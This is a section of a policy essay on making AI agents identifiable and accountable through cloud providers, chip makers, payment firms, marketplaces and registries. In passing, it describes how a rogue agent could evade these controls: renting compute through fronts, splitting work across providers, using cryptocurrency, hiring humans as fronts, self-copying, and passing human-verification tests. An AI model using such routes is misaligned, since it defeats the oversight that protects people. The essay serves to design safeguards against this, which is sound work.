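### What each gatekeeper must do, and what it could do

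Cloud providers are the obvious place to start, since a few large ones own most of the world's AI compute. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would make American providers verify foreign customers' identities, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Commerce Department Proposes KYC AI Rules for IaaS* (2024) explains. (KYC stands for "know your customer", and IaaS for rented computing infrastructure.) Providers would also have to report foreign transactions that could lead to the training of certain large AI models.

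The rule does not seem to have taken effect. The policy tracker AGORA lists it as not enacted in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*. VOVE ID's *KYC for Cloud and AI Providers*, a vendor's guide from 2026, describes the final version as still to come.

The rule would also bind foreign resellers through the American providers that supply them, and officials could bar particular foreigners or whole countries, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *The long arm of US AI regulation reaches through the cloud*. That could matter a great deal to a foreign company planning a large training run, but it would do less to constrain a single agent, which could rent a few chips through an American front or from a provider the rule doesn't cover.

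A customer refused by one provider may also spread the work over several providers or countries, as Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. Providers could counter this by pooling their records, but competitors and governments would have to cooperate. A small agent needs so little compute that nearly every country with some to spare would have to take part to exclude it. Blycha and colleagues also cite October 2026 research by Anthropic suggesting that AI models may be able to copy themselves without a data center.

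Enforcing rules through chip makers would require fewer governments to cooperate, because a handful of countries dominate the production of advanced chips and the machines that make them. The United States already controls exports of both, and VOVE ID reports that American export licenses for advanced chips have required checks on customers since January 2026. Export controls have done little, however, to stop companies from renting chips abroad, as Chinese developers did in Malaysia.

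One design would build the checking into the chip itself, using thousands of small security blocks. Each block would use up an allowance as the chip worked and require a new license when the allowance ran out. The blocks would take up less than 1 percent of an Nvidia H100, but Ansari classes such metering as needing more research. He cites estimates that development would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to be in use.

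Existing tools are designed to detect AI training, which an agent merely running on eight chips doesn't do. Software can recognize training from power use and network traffic with 95 percent accuracy when customers cooperate, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work. Even a perfect count of an agent's calculations would not show who ordered them.

Payment firms have the strongest duties today, because banks in most countries must identify their customers. Regulators would still have to decide whether an agent's registration satisfied those rules. Hadfield and colleagues discuss limits on agents' transactions and procedures for freezing rogue agents' accounts. The campaign against pirated software suggests that a few card networks and their banks can enforce rules like these across borders if someone keeps making test purchases.

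But Hadfield and colleagues warn that strict rules could push agents toward cryptocurrency. They suggest that developers train agents to refuse to use it unless a person explicitly tells them to. This might restrain ordinary agents built on closed models. It would be weak protection with open-weight models, since users have already stripped most of the safeguards from one that OpenAI released. Controlling cryptocurrency would require most countries with large exchanges to cooperate.

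Online marketplaces and app stores could refuse to let AI agents sell through them. American law has required marketplaces to verify high-volume sellers since 2023, and EU law has required them to collect traders' details since 2024. A country or bloc with a large market can enforce such a duty for its own customers without help from others. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* reports that Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill in 2026 that would create a federal framework for consumer-facing agents.

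Sites that host open-weight models have no comparable general duty to check who downloads them. Such a duty would matter only if nearly every country imposed it, and it would not affect the copies people already have.

### A registration bought in a lenient country

Shipowners who dislike one country's rules can register their ships in another, and Cowen and Pearson expect that AI agents could compare jurisdictions far more cheaply than companies with teams of lawyers. Arbel and colleagues therefore propose that countries recognize one another's A-corps only if they meet minimum standards. They suggest the Basel Accords on banking as a model, and expect that if large jurisdictions act first, others will join.

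But a shared minimum isn't sufficient. Regulators working under the same Basel accord treated conduits very differently, and in the shell-company tests, a jurisdiction's laws were a poor predictor of what its providers did.

The ratings that European ports give to ships' flags offer a better model. Countries could rate agent registers by testing them with applications under invented names and by checking how often a listed owner is real and able to pay. Every agent on a poorly rated register would face extra checks, as ships under poorly rated flags do. Fake registers are a growing problem at sea, but they should be easier to exclude for agents, because software can reject a signature from any register not on an approved list.

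Recognition would not affect trade among businesses in countries that did not take part, so a lenient register could still sell registrations, but they would be worth less as more large markets refused to accept them.

### Agents that pass as people

Arbel and colleagues would not require people to identify themselves more than they already do, so a seller who saw no credential would have to decide whether the customer was a person or an unregistered agent posing as one. Agents in an experiment called AI Village have already tried to pass a test meant to confirm that a user is human.

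An agent could also pay someone to open an account as a front. The law could hold that person liable, but Cowen and Pearson point out that victims could collect little from a front who has little money. Penalties might still make fronts scarcer within one country, just as Russia's ban on registering accounts for others made Russian phone numbers scarcer.

Making every customer prove that they are human would be the most thorough measure, but it also faces the strongest privacy objection. Noema's *We Need A Way To Prove Personhood Online* describes such proof as constitutional infrastructure, because it would help determine who can speak and trade online. The requirement would mostly inconvenience honest people, and a determined agent could get around it by hiring a person to provide the proof.

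Hadfield and colleagues describe a milder system, which participants designed at a workshop in August 2026. A third-party registry would record the person or company behind each agent, but a shop would see only a pseudonym that worked like a license plate. A neutral party could hold the sensitive records and release them only through due process after an agent caused harm. Arbel and colleagues compare their version to a credit card, which a shop can verify without learning everything the bank knows about the customer.

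Pseudonyms make enforcement harder. If an agent shows each shop a different pseudonym, the shops cannot track its owner, but they also cannot warn each other about the agent. The registry would have to pass on the warning, and a registry that could connect all of an agent's dealings would attract hackers and governments.

Hadfield and colleagues would require stricter checks for riskier transactions. An agent might need no identification for a small purchase, but would need it to open a bank account, rent AI chips or make biological materials. Banks already check their customers, so the largest new burden would fall on companies that rent out chips or make biological materials. The checks would miss most small frauds by unregistered agents.
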